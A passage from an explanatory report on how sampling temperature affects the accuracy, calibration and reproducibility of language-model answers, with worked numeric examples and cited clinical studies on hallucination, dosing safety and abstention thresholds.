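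Yang and colleagues also show that calibration can transfer poorly between subjects. They trained simple predictors to estimate a model's expected accuracy from its internal activations before it answered. For gpt-oss-20b on the hard factual questions in SimpleQA, a predictor trained on similar questions had an error of 0.03, and one trained on trivia had an error of 0.09. A predictor trained on school mathematics had an error of 0.86 because it predicted success on questions the model nearly always got wrong.

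### Errors from binning and grading

The expected calibration error depends on how the researcher sorts answers into bins. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) uses 15 equal-width bins, a common choice. Wide bins can hide errors. If half the answers in a bin have a confidence of 0.82 and are right 92 per cent of the time, and the rest have a confidence of 0.98 and are right 88 per cent of the time, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so the bin's error is zero. Putting the two groups in separate bins would give an error of 0.10 for each.

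When a bin contains few answers, chance alone can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. For a perfectly calibrated model with a confidence of 0.5, the average gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.12 in a bin of ten answers and 0.04 in a bin of a hundred. Researchers should therefore report the number of answers per bin and repeat the calculation with different bins. SmoothECE, a measure from Nakkiran and colleagues, avoids fixed bins by averaging over nearby confidences, but it still requires a choice of how widely to average.

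Even with better binning, calibration error does not measure how well confidence ranks answers. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three sources of confidence: the model's stated confidence, the consistency of its answers and its internal activations. Their calibration errors were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, too close to tell apart. Yet consistency had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence, meaning that it was much better at separating groups of answers with different accuracies.

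Grading errors affect the temperature sweep. If a grader marks 5 per cent of correct answers wrong and 5 per cent of wrong answers correct at every temperature, a true difference of 2 points shrinks to 1.8, and the test needs about a quarter more questions to detect it. Error rates that vary with temperature are worse, because they can produce a difference where none exists. Suppose warmer sampling leads to unusual wordings, and the grader rejects 3 per cent of correct answers at T = 1 but none under greedy decoding. If true accuracy is 60 per cent at both settings, greedy decoding would appear 1.8 points better.

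Checking the grades takes little work because few questions affect the result. In the design with 2,000 questions, about 200 change between correct and incorrect, and a reviewer who does not know which temperature produced each answer can regrade those by hand. The reviewer should also regrade a random sample of the others, since the grader may have missed some changes. Grouping needs a similar check at the ranking stage. If the grouping model treats "Canberra" and "Canberra, ACT" as different answers, it splits the correct answer's share and may rank a wrong answer first.

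### Access to log-probabilities

Commercial interfaces do not always provide log-probabilities, and those that do may list only the most probable tokens at each step. A short list is often enough for a multiple-choice question, but not for calculating the exact entropy in the formula for long answers or the total probability of all the wordings of one answer.

Sampling can estimate an answer's probability without log-probabilities, by measuring the share of sampled answers that have the same meaning. It requires only an interface that allows T = 1 and many repeated requests. But if the service applies a hidden temperature or removes unlikely tokens before sampling, the shares estimate probabilities under that altered distribution. The paired sweep needs even less access, because it uses only the text of the answers and a working temperature setting.

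Where log-probabilities are available, the user needs to know whether the service calculates them before or after applying the temperature. To test this, the user can send the same prompt at T = 1 and T = 0.5 and compare the difference between the log-probabilities of two candidates for the first token. In the Canberra example, the log-probabilities of Canberra and Sydney differ by 0.69 at T = 1. If the difference is still 0.69 at T = 0.5, the service calculates them before applying the temperature, and if it doubles to 1.39, the service calculates them afterward.

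Confusing probabilities calculated before and after temperature is applied can create a false calibration result. If a calibrated model gave Canberra a probability of 0.60 but the service reported values after a temperature of 0.5, the probability would appear to be 0.78, and the user would wrongly conclude that the model was overconfident. The original probabilities can be recovered by multiplying the log-probabilities by T and rescaling the resulting probabilities to sum to 1, but this requires the complete list of tokens. Differences between tokens' log-probabilities don't need the rescaling step. Zhou and colleagues chose the logit gap partly because a single temperature multiplies every gap by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged.

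### Retesting after model updates

A provider can update a hosted model without changing its name, and further training can alter both its calibration and its ranking. Measurements made on the old version may then no longer support the chosen temperature. Changing the prompt can have the same effect, so users should record the prompt, the date and all sampling settings, along with the exact model version where the provider offers one.

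A small fixed set of questions can detect large changes in accuracy. With 500 questions, of which a tenth change between correct and incorrect, a paired comparison of the old and new versions has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 4-point difference but will usually miss a 1-point difference. A sudden shift in agreement rates or first-token log-probabilities on the same prompts also suggests that the model or its settings have changed, and checking for this requires no grading.

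The routine check should include at least two temperatures, because stable accuracy at the current temperature does not show that it is still the best one. For example, an update that sharpens the probabilities without changing the top answers can make sampling at T = 1 much more accurate while leaving greedy accuracy unchanged. If the difference in accuracy between the temperatures has changed by more than sampling error can explain, the user should repeat the full sweep.

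## When a temperature can be recommended for safety-relevant use

Lowering the temperature is free and makes a model's answers steadier, but researchers in medicine have more often recommended other safeguards. *Addressing 6 challenges in generative AI for digital health*, a scoping review, counted 11 papers (9.2 per cent) that suggested changing model settings such as temperature to reduce hallucinations, and 49 (41 per cent) that recommended expert review. Experiments on clinical tasks mostly support that preference.

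### False details planted in clinical cases

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, published a direct test in *Communications Medicine* in 2025. Physicians wrote 300 patient cases, each with one invented detail, such as a nonexistent disease or laboratory test, and six language models interpreted them. According to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025), a news report on the study, the researchers counted a response as a hallucination if it endorsed the false detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. A response passed if it expressed uncertainty, flagged the detail as possibly wrong or did not mention it.

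At default settings, the models hallucinated in 50 to 82.7 per cent of cases. Medical Economics reports that lowering the temperature had "no real impact", and Fan and colleagues cite the study as finding no significant reduction at a temperature of 0. Neither source gives the hallucination rate at 0, so a small benefit remains possible.

Changing the prompt helped much more. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes a second run of the cases, in which the researchers added a one-line warning that the information might be inaccurate. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) later repeated the test with GPT-5, which was easier to mislead than GPT-4o without the warning but much harder to mislead with it.

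| Responses that accepted the false detail, per cent | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six models | 66 | 44 |
| GPT-4o | 53 | 23 |
| GPT-5 (later test) | 65 | 8 |

The invented detail is part of the prompt, so it affects the probabilities before temperature changes them. Suppose a model has two possible responses to a case and accepts the invented disease with a probability of 0.66. Applying T = 0.5 to the whole response raises that to 0.79. If a warning first reduces the probability to 0.44, the same temperature lowers it further, to 0.38. As in the sweeps described earlier, gains and losses on different cases may have offset each other, which could explain the small overall effect.

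### Clinical questions at two temperatures

In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) tested ten open models on 1,810 multiple-choice questions from 11 clinical specialties. They drew ten answers per question at T = 0.6 and measured uncertainty with semantic entropy. When they repeated the experiment at T = 1.0, the models' accuracy ranking and the quality of the uncertainty estimates changed little, but DeepSeek-R1-70B, a reasoning model, became less accurate and less well calibrated.

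Models' accuracy can change even when their ranking stays the same. The T = 1.0 results appear to cover the six most common specialties. On these, DeepSeek averaged about 85 per cent in the main experiment and 77 per cent at T = 1.0. The small Llama-3.2-3B fell from 52 to 42 per cent and the biomedical model Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B from 75 to 70 per cent, while six of the ten models changed by less than two points. The main accuracy figures come from greedy decoding, so part of these losses may occur between T = 0 and T = 0.6.

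At T = 1.0, DeepSeek had the highest calibration error of the ten models (0.119) but also the highest AUROC (0.898). Its uncertainty scores still separated right answers from wrong ones very well, although they no longer matched its accuracy. Testoni and Calixto do not explain the decline in calibration. They suggest that testing more temperatures, with separate validation questions, might support settings specific to a model, specialty or type of question.

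Other biomedical tests found no steady advantage for T = 0, mostly in older models:

- *Benchmarking large language models for identifying transcription factor regulatory interactions* asked how certain proteins regulate genes. On one type of question, GPT-4o scored 45.2 per cent at the default temperature and 44.5 per cent at 0.
- In *Dictionary-Augmented Large Language Model Postprocessing for Bilingual Code-Switched Medical Speech Recognition*, GPT-4o corrected transcripts of nursing notes slightly better at 0.6 than at 0. Four Claude models and GPT-4.1 hardly changed.
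- *Graph retrieval augmented large language models* tested three GPT models on rare genetic diseases at temperatures from 0 to 1. Supplying retrieved reference information cut the variation in accuracy between temperatures by 54 per cent on average.

### Knowledge that the model lacks

The last of these results fits an argument in *Toward Epistemic Stability* by Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), who work at Trane Technologies, a maker of heating and cooling equipment. They accept that a low temperature can reduce variation between runs, but argue that it cannot prevent errors that come from missing, outdated or incorrect associations in the model's parameters. They therefore do not use it to reduce hallucinations.

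In one company's system, the model interpreted abbreviations such as MAT (mixed air temperature) differently from one session to the next, and its diagnoses often referred to the wrong component. If a model lacks the meaning of an abbreviation, greedy decoding may only make it repeat the same wrong reading. A glossary in the prompt supplies the meaning. A judge model preferred the answers written with a glossary in 77 of 100 runs, and those written with detailed equipment data in all 100. The judge was the same model that had written the answers, so these figures don't establish factual accuracy.

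Errors also accumulate in long outputs. If errors are independent and a better temperature raises the accuracy of each item in a ten-item parts list from 90 to 91 per cent, the chance that the whole list is right rises only from 35 to 39 per cent. Freeman and colleagues add that real errors tend to cluster, because one early misreading makes the items that depend on it wrong too.

A low temperature can still have a modest role in a system that gives the model the facts. The bedside monitor in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* writes short summaries at T = 0.2 to keep them consistent. It relies on other safeguards for accuracy. The prompt contains every number the summary should mention, and a filter rejects any number that does not come from the prompt. The filter does not catch misinterpretations of real numbers, and a lower temperature would not reliably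 prevent them.

### Severe errors and average accuracy

Most temperature sweeps count all errors equally, which can hide large differences in safety. The benchmark in *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) tests whether models give safe answers to questions about taking more of an over-the-counter medicine. Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o-mini had almost the same accuracy (53.0 and 54.3 per cent), but their false approval rates were 14.0 and 48.2 per cent.

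A change in temperature could also improve accuracy but increase harm, by producing fewer minor errors and more dangerous ones. Suppose lowering the temperature raises accuracy from 90 to 92 per cent but increases dangerous errors from one to two per 100 answers. If a minor error counts as one unit of harm and a dangerous error as 100, total harm per 100 answers rises from 109 to 206 units.

A safety test therefore needs to record the severity of each error. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, sort errors in orthodontic advice into clinical, operational and epistemic tiers, because an invented treatment protocol can affect a clinician's actions differently from an invented citation. The test also needs enough severe cases. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the most dangerous failures occurred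 at the clinical extremes, and the system assigned too low a priority to 52 per cent of true emergencies. A test set of mostly routine complaints could miss these failures.

Ruling out rare errors requires many test answers. If 300 independent answers contain no dangerous error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that it is below 0.1 per cent requires about 3,000 answers with no dangerous errors at each temperature being considered.

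Low temperatures may also suppress unlikely diagnoses that a doctor needs to consider. *Piloting Temperature-Driven Variability in Emergency Diagnostic Accuracy* raises this concern about lists of possible diagnoses in emergency medicine. For example, a model might attribute a patient's chest pain to a muscle strain with a probability of 0.9 and to a tear in the aorta with a probability of 0.1. At T = 0.5, it would name the tear in only about 1 per cent of answers. Asking explicitly for dangerous alternatives is more dependable than raising the temperature, since even at T = 1 nine answers in ten would leave out the tear.

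### Repeated errors and false reassurance

At a low temperature, a wrong answer to a common question can reach almost everyone who asks it. Suppose 1,000 patients ask the same question, and the model gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.6 at T = 1. About 600 of them receive it at T = 1, and all 1,000 do under greedy decoding. If the model has only one other answer, two patients who compare answers will find a disagreement 48 per cent of the time at T = 1 and never under greedy decoding. A disagreement might prompt them to ask a pharmacist.

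One advantage of an error that occurs every time is that a single test run reveals it, so developers can correct it before release if the test includes the question.

Consistency is weak evidence of accuracy in the dosing benchmark. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, GPT-5.6-terra was the most consistent of eight models over five runs, at 93.6 per cent, but was only 54.8 per cent accurate. Consistency exceeded accuracy by 25 to 40 percentage points in every model.

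A consistent answer can also hide a borderline case. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) compared providers' default settings with T = 0 in simulations of mental-health patients. Near the boundary for treatment, the models at T = 0 gave a result on one side without indicating that the case was close. That result also differed from the centre of the default distribution, so greedy decoding did more than remove noise around a typical answer. A clinician who saw only the T = 0 result would have no reason to order a second assessment.

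### Why T = 0 may not reproduce the same text

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw, but the logits can still vary slightly. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they are added can affect the last digits of the sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A model computes its logits from many such sums, and a server may carry them out in a different order depending on its hardware and on how many other requests it is processing.

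These differences rarely matter when one token is clearly ahead. But if the top two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can reverse their order. The model then conditions every later token on different text, and the two answers may diverge completely.

Services also implement a temperature of 0 differently, because the formula cannot divide by 0. Some switch to greedy decoding, while others may substitute a very small positive temperature.

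*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* concludes that a decoding instruction is "a request and not a guarantee". In 2,880 runs, it measured category flipping, in which repeated runs put the same simulated group in different clinical categories. Across all models, flipping fell from 31.7 per cent at the default settings to 13.1 per cent at T = 0. For GLM-4.7, it fell by 3.7 percentage points, but the 95 per cent interval ran from a fall of 9.8 to a rise of 2.0, so the setting had no clear effect on that model.

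The practical effect can still be small when the output is a short label. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* used T = 0.1 because several providers do not guarantee identical output at 0. The researchers then ran 192 cases at both 0 and 0.1 with eight model configurations, and 97.5 per cent of the 1,536 pairs of diagnoses agreed. Some of the remaining 2.5 per cent may be ordinary variation between runs. They could not include two Claude configurations because the provider had since retired those versions. An organisation that must be able to reproduce its advice therefore needs to store the text of each answer, since a record of the settings may not be enough to regenerate it.

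### Where calibration matters

Calibration matters most when a system has to decide whether to answer at all. Suppose a right answer gains 1 unit, a wrong one costs 9, and abstaining gains and costs nothing. If an answer is correct with probability c, the average gain from giving it is

c − 9(1 − c) = 10c − 9

This is positive only if c is above 0.9. In general, if a right answer gains G and a wrong one loses L, answering has positive expected value only when c exceeds L / (G + L). Raising L from 9 to 19, with G unchanged, raises the threshold to 0.95.

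A calibrated model can apply this rule directly, but an overconfident one may answer when it should abstain. If a model gives 90 per cent confidence to answers that are right 60 per cent of the time, those answers appear to break even but lose an average of 3 units each (0.6 − 9 × 0.4). Deciding whether to answer depends on the size of the probability, whereas choosing the top answer depends only on how the probabilities rank.

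Lowering the temperature raises the top answer's probability, so a system that takes its confidence from the cooled probabilities can make the same error even if the model is calibrated. If the better of two answers has a probability of 0.7 at T = 1, cooling to T = 0.3 raises it to 0.94. That passes the threshold of 0.9, but giving the answer loses 2 units on average.

Calibration is not sufficient, because a calibrated model that assigns 80 per cent confidence to every answer would always abstain at a threshold of 90 per cent. Testoni and Calixto similarly found that the uncertainty scores of three OpenAI models were well calibrated but surprisingly poor at separating right answers from wrong ones.

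Agreement between samples can help decide when to abstain, but it does not replace checking accuracy. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) repeated questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B averaged 72 per cent accuracy at 0.3. At the two higher temperatures, it answered about 60 per cent of the questions consistently and got 79 per cent of those right. Even those consistent answers would lose an average of 1.1 units each under the costs above. BioMistral-7B also answered many questions consistently, but it got fewer than a third of them right.

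The threshold also has to hold in the specialty where clinicians will use the system. Testoni and Calixto tested conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers designed to contain the correct one at a chosen rate, here 90 per cent. With Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, the sets contained the correct answer 90.1 per cent of the time overall but 86.2 per cent of the time on infectious diseases. A hospital that relied on the overall figure would underestimate the risk in its infectious-disease clinic. Llama-3.1-70B reached 85.5 per cent overall and missed the target in every specialty and question type.

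### Developers' rules on temperature

Users cannot follow a temperature recommendation if the model has no temperature setting, as Fan and colleagues found when they ran OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 models on their benchmark. Google advises users to keep Gemini 3 at 1.0, saying that the models' reasoning is "optimized for the default setting". This reason is about how Google tuned the models and does not depend on whether their probabilities are calibrated.

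Most of the other models in the same benchmark, including Claude, DeepSeek and GLM models, ran at T = 0. Some model interfaces still restricted the temperature setting in August 2026, when *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual medical benchmark, set the temperature to 0.7 where the interface accepted it and left the setting out elsewhere. Its scores therefore come from models run at different temperatures, some of them unknown.

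Published reports disagree about GPT-5. *Evaluating GPT-5 for Melanoma Detection Using Dermoscopic Images* reports nearly identical results at temperatures of 0 and 1, and Freeman and colleagues report using 0.7 through Microsoft's Azure service. Different versions or services may have had different rules about temperature. The nearly identical results could mean that the model is insensitive to temperature, but they could equally mean that the service accepted the setting and ignored it. Under either explanation, the model missed about a third of the malignant cases in the melanoma test at T = 0, where its sensitivity was 64.8 per cent.

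A user can check whether a service applies the temperature setting by sending one open-ended request, such as naming a random city, 20 times at T = 0 and 20 times at T = 1. If the answers vary equally at both settings, the service is probably ignoring the parameter. Even if the setting works, the developer may advise against the chosen value. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* ran Gemini-3-Flash at T = 0, and the model gave the same score every time in three quarters of the test conditions.

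These rules apply to particular model versions, and a new release may add or remove the temperature setting. An organisation should check the developer's documentation for the exact version and service it uses, and check again after each update. Safety procedures should not require T = 0 for every model, because it cannot be set on some of them.

### Recommendations by condition

The table below assumes that the user has followed the protocol described earlier to test the model on questions like those it will face. "Ranking verified" means that the user tested complete answers and found that the model's most probable answer was also the one most often correct. For a vote, this must hold at the temperature used to draw the samples.

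In three cases, no row applies. If the model lacks the necessary knowledge, the system needs a source of facts or a human expert. If the provider has changed the model since the test, it needs a new test. If the test was too small to detect the dangerous errors, it needs a larger one.

| Answers drawn | Abstention | Ranking verified | Temperature setting | Recommendation supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
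| One | No | Yes | Available | Greedy decoding or a low temperature, if a paired sweep confirms the gain and shows no increase in severe errors |
| One | No | No | Available | None for accuracy; a low temperature only for steadier output, and no value well above 1 |
| One, plus extra samples for confidence | Yes | Yes | Available | A low temperature for the answer and T = 1 for the extra samples, with the confidence calibrated on labelled data |
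| One, plus extra samples for confidence | Yes | No | Available | None for the answer; T = 1 for the extra samples, with the abstention threshold tested on the answers as delivered |
| Several, with a vote | Yes or no | Yes | Available | The temperature that does best in a sweep with the planned number of samples, often between 0.5 and 1 in tests on mathematics |
| Several, with a vote | Yes or no | No | Available | None, because a vote can make a wrong answer more frequent |
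| Any number | Yes or no | Yes or no | Available, but the developer advises against changing it | The default, unless a sweep that also counts looping and unreadable answers shows a benefit |
| Any number | Yes or no | Yes or no | Unavailable | None; test the model as supplied, and rely on sources, warnings in the prompt and expert review |
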